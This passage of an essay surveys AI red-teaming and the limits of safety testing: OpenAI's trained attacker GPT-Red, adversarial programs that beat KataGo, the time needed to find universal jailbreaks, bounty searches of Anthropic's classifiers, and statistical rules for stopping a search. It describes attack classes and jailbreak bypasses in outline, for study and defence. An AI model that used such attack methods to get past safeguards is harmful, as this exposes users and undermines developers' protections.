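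GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows what the attack training added. Wallace and colleagues put both in the same harness and gave them ten tasks that involved making a coding agent leak data. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, and each attacker had three runs. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept succeeding while generating the same amount of text.

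The weaker attacker probably wouldn't have caught up here even with more effort. But ten tasks and three runs are a small sample, and a stalled search sometimes starts making progress again, as AFL's did in libxml2.

Wallace and colleagues also reran scenarios from a late-2025 public contest in which people had tried to plant prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1, by then an old model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

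Some of that gap comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. But GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests, so the training helped too.

An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a new class of attack, in which a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already released, so OpenAI had evidently missed the weakness in earlier testing or left it unrepaired. Wallace and colleagues add that other researchers discovered the same class independently, which means that finding it didn't require a specially trained attacker.

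Wallace and colleagues expect that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't considered, but they offer this as a general caution and don't list known failures. GPT-Red works towards goals that someone else sets, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. Panfilov and colleagues note that people have discovered several strategies that automated methods tend not to produce, and that these strategies work on many models.

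The choice of training opponents also affects which attacks the attacker learns. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained it against nine defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one defender often failed on others.

A much smaller project suggests that attack training can have an effect without OpenAI's budget. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, April 2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to write attacks for any goal stated in ordinary language. GPT-Red's training, by contrast, took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

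The trained Qwen model was more successful than the untrained one, even on goals it hadn't been trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues judged success on those goals with detectors not used in training, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy its training grader. They compared it with the untrained version rather than with people. Its targets were small models, so the result doesn't show how it would do against a leading system.

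OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. GPT-5.6 did worse on indirect injections when OpenAI tested it with attacks and types of task left out of the training. It resisted between just over half and 89% of these, depending on the test, although grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. These figures don't measure how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker trained specifically to beat it. Researchers have trained such attackers several times against programs that play Go.

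### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a cleaner case because the rules determine the winner, so there is no unreliable grader. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against copies of itself, which is also a search for weaknesses, because a copy that finds one will win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, purely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

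Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one exploited a different weakness. KataGo misjudges whether large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when it made 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play better than the best humans. Against KataGo without the new rule, the adversary won 72% of games even at ten million steps per move.

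Neither adversary is a strong player, since amateurs can beat both. They are only good at finding and exploiting KataGo's flaws. A general measure of playing strength would have ranked them far below KataGo, so it would not have predicted their wins. Their one advantage over an ordinary opponent was that they could consult KataGo's neural network about any position. But human experts later learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

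From December 2022, KataGo's developers included ring positions in its training, and it became very good at beating the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The other was a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They trained fresh adversaries against all three:

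| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every row involves a different attacker. Tseng and colleagues asked whether repeated defence could exhaust the possible attacks, and nine rounds were not enough to do so.

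But most of the new adversaries found gaps in the repair of an old flaw, rather than flaws with a new underlying cause. In all but one row, the adversary used some version of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91% of games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences also made attacks require more computation. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. No later published study appears to have tested this.

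### Newer systems that take longer to break

Evidence from expert red-teamers seems to support the opposite conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak, a method that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took them 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one.

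More recently, The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against harmful cybersecurity requests. That figure is for a different kind of misuse, so it doesn't extend the earlier comparison.

The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours exaggerates how much harder discovery became, because the experts used an already public weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

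Even with equal starting points, the times would show only how hard it was to find one jailbreak in each system. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses, and an expert would need an average of 140 hours to find any particular one. An expert looking for all 20 at once would find the first in an average of seven hours. A system with one weakness that takes an average of seven hours to find would give the same result. To see whether either system was running out of weaknesses, the experts would have to keep searching and record how long each later find took.

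A developer can also lengthen the time to the first jailbreak by removing the easiest weakness before releasing the next system, even if every other weakness remains. Anyone can still break the older system in 10 minutes if it hasn't changed.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Davies, a member of the UK institute, calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". In one model, Davies's team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Results also vary between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). That figure is a lower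 limit for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a different attacker might pay less.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences rather than to more intelligent models. The institute's data support this, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, capability explained 83% of the variation in targets' worst results after they excluded the four early Llama models.

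The disagreement may arise because their targets ranged from a tiny model to some of the best then available, while their attackers were fairly weak. The institute used attacks by people in a public competition. A model's intelligence may protect it from weak attackers but do much less against skilled ones.

Newer versions aren't always harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports overall attack success rates of 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 refused fewer prompts, which explains some of the increase over Fable 5. But the success rate of single-message persuasion attempts also rose, from 0.42% to 7.63%, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared only prompts that the models had answered.

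According to Davies, every advance by defenders has led the UK AI Security Institute's team to develop more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A system that took seven hours to break in 2025 might therefore take less time now, even if nobody has changed it.

### Returning to old models

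Few studies have tested newer attackers on an old, unchanged model. The closest comparison comes from the contest scenarios on GPT-5.1, where GPT-Red attacked the same model as the human contestants and succeeded far more often. Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on a range of GPT-5 models. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. Replaying attacks doesn't search for new ones, so an attacker that could adapt to each old model would probably find more failures.

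They also ran a smaller, more controlled test, saving copies of an attacker and a defender at several stages of self-play. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every saved defender, including the early ones. The early defenders hadn't changed, so they must have had weaknesses that the early attackers either couldn't find or found less often. But attackers trained against a defender that wasn't learning improved mainly against that defender, and did worse against others.

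The nine rounds of Go included a similar test. Three intermediate versions of KataGo had seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the final version of KataGo, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

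A stronger attacker doesn't always find more failures. The main counterexample is the early Llama models, which stayed hard to break even when Panfilov and colleagues used much more capable attackers. But that result covers only four attack methods and 25 attempts per request. Llama 3 8B, one of these models, eventually failed on every request in the repeated-attempt experiments described earlier. The graders and settings differed, but the model probably had many failures that capable attackers missed in 25 attempts and that simple repetition could find.

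## When can a tester say that the search is finished?

A tester who has found no flaws for a long time still has to decide whether to stop. That record puts an upper limit on how often the artifact fails, but only for uses that resemble the tests.

### What a clean run allows

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible:

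(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The Good–Turing estimate after such a search would be zero, so the rule of three is more informative.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a day, it could fail up to 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day takes three million clean trials. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

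The limit also depends on the oracle and on the trials being independent. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 600 a day. If the tester sent 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, only 100 of the 10,000 trials are independent, and the limit rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Finally, the test inputs have to resemble what people will send, and an attacker breaks this condition on purpose. Suppose a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards appears in one in a trillion ordinary conversations. At a million conversations a day, ordinary users would send it about once in 2,700 years, and 10,000 typical test conversations would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers the prompt can send it in every conversation.

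Testers can instead recruit attackers and treat each hour of attack as a trial. If no trial succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the hourly success rate of similar attackers, but not of attackers with better skills, tools or information.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI testers did. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a program whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a program would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

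Testers can't shorten the test enough by repairing flaws along the way and extrapolating with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and assumed that each repair would keep lowering the failure rate by the same factor. Finding the last flaw alone would take between 19 and 66 years, even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation. The Bishop–Bloomfield bound also falls too slowly, taking 368 million hours of use to reach one failure per billion hours even for a program with a single flaw.

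Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program will run for another *t* hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It must run for a billion hours without a failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. A tester who wants to claim a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must be almost certain of the claim before the test begins.

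That belief could come from other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds, including the developer's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all *n* past projects, and we know nothing else, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. A proof that a program is correct can contain mistakes or describe the program's surroundings inaccurately, though they thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. Simple designs and small changes to trusted designs also help. Combining all this evidence supports stronger claims, but not dramatically stronger ones.

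They also suggested designing systems so that no program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Butler and Finelli wrote that, for the most critical software, engineers must extrapolate or reason without experiments when they choose between methods such as formal verification and redundant programs.

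Cheaper computing has since made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that doubts about the oracle and the software running the tests matter more in longer tests. If there is a 5% chance that a program has a serious failure that the oracle can't recognise, a billion clean trials would leave that chance almost unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others attributed to them, because how much a tester can establish depends on the system and the evidence.

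### Two searches of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show that flaws can still turn up after a test finds none. The classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, and block content that written rules forbid. Anthropic wanted them to stop universal jailbreaks.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a private bounty programme with prizes of up to $15,000. They invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Based on usage logs and participants' own accounts, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports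 they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

The participants did find weaknesses, though. Nine reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard. Willison objected at the time that even a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would reveal worrying gaps. Another report seemed to show complete success, but only because a deployment error let text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count that as a failure of the classifiers, although it would have been just as useful to an attacker.

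In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The results chart's description also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who never got that far. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

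The second search doesn't prove that the first had missed a flaw, because the system had changed. The private prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. The public challenge apparently used the later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Participants in the challenge could also check their answers with an automated grader, while most participants in the private programme had one retry after feedback. The questions, the people and the prizes differed too.

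Even if nothing had changed, one universal jailbreak in the challenge would not have been very surprising. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a success are consistent with a rate of up to 0.64 successes per 1,000 hours, or about 2.4 in the challenge's 3,700 hours.

The rule of three also assumes a constant chance of success, but all four successes came in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of that would be under 1%. Participants were presumably building on what they had learned, so their chance of success rose as they worked, and the rule would have been too optimistic on the fifth day.

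### What happened to the later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further bounty searches of four versions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column of the table shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

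| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, but one find in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that it is the safest. At the two-stage version's rate, the same number of attempts would produce at most one find about 48% of the time. Even with the oldest version, a search of that length would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These calculations treat all attempts as equally skilled, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments between versions, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

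The two-stage version is a clearer example than the 2025 challenges of some testers finding a flaw that others missed. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Better access can make testers more effective too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers the classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks. It adds that working with the same outside teams over time uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations could.

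### Rules for stopping

Many testers stop when their estimate of residual risk falls below a threshold. The estimate applies only if the search continues in the same way, and a tester who keeps restarting the test can also end up accepting a flawed program. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 uses, and the tester will accept it after 3,000 clean trials in a row. The program has only a 5% chance of passing a single run. But if the tester responds to each failure with a repair that doesn't work and then starts a new run, the program has an even chance of passing within 14 runs. The threshold is safer if the tester also counts the failed runs or has good evidence that the repairs worked.

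Another rule is to plant some flaws and stop once the searcher has found most of them. If it finds 90 of 100 planted flaws and 45 real ones, it has probably found about 90% of the real ones too, which puts their total at 50. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. People can plant only flaws that they can think of, and these may be easier to find. If the searcher found only 30% of the real flaws, there are 150. The planted sample also has to be large, because a searcher that finds all of 30 planted flaws could still be missing up to about 10% of similar ones.

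A tester who stops when independent searchers keep finding the same flaws may stop too early, because searchers who never communicate can still miss the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens with teams that write separate versions of the same program. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to searchers. Two searchers who each miss 10% of the flaws will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same hard ones.

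Independence is also hard to check. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

Some organisations raise the reward for a flaw until somebody claims it, and treat an unclaimed reward as a sign that flaws have become expensive to find. This assumes that capable people know about the offer and find it worthwhile. An expert who charges $100 an hour and expects to need 300 hours won't try for $15,000, even if success is certain. The offer is worth even less if only the first finder gets paid. An attacker who can earn more by using the flaw has no financial reason to report it. Like the time to a first jailbreak, the reward reflects only the cheapest flaw to find, not how many others remain.

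The payment terms also affect what people look for. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, and acknowledged that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. In the public challenge, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and all the complete successes came on the sixth and seventh days. But participants had also spent more time on the challenge by then, so we can't tell how much the money contributed.

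The remaining rule is to finish with a search by a stronger model than any used before. Of the five rules, only this one directly tests whether greater capability reveals more flaws. It can also check the other rules. If a tester estimated from the overlap between earlier searchers that five flaws were left, and the new model finds 50, the estimate was too low.

A clean result from the stronger model can still mislead, because the model may have had too little time or an unsuitable harness, or may miss flaws that weaker searchers would have found. In curl, Aisle's system found six vulnerabilities just after Mythos and OpenAI's scanner had found none. The result also goes out of date. If a program stays in use for ten years, attackers will be able to search it with models released during those years, so the tester has to repeat the final search as better models appear.

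### How companies word a search that found little

Anthropic's claims at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are a recent example. The model has classifiers that pass high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as concluding that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

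If testers find no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, the rule of three still allows for up to three in the next 1,000. A hundred similar attackers, each working ten hours a week, could therefore find up to three a week. Anthropic expected attackers to be motivated to get around the safeguards, and the news site VKTR reports that the company thought it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much better future attackers might be than the bounty participants.

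VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the launch. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. So whether the safeguards had failed depended partly on who judged the outputs.

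Fable 5 later became unavailable for a time. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* attributes this partly to one researcher's bypass, and claims that 0DIN already had eleven jailbreaks by then. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, so it benefits if people believe many remain. Its claim is also compatible with Anthropic's, because it's possible that none of the eleven was universal.

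When Anthropic restored the model, it invited researchers to keep submitting jailbreaks and proposed a scale for rating their severity. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools and partly by how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find would score zero for discoverability. That score could become too low once a stronger model can find the same jailbreak in an afternoon, so a rating needs a date and occasional review.

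Average results can also make a search seem more reassuring than it should. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that both models resisted most attacks, but that the overall figures understate their remaining weaknesses. Fixed disguises for harmful requests almost never worked, so adding more of them to the test would have lowered the attacks' average success rate without making either model safer.

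Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production classifiers more carefully in one respect. It gives the number of hours and attempts, and says that no red-teamer has "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak. But it doesn't mention that outside experts had broken the two-stage version, a fact reported only in the footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. A fuller statement would be that bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours, that similar people would need at least 580 hours on average to find one (with 95% confidence), and that experts with automated tools had already broken an earlier version.
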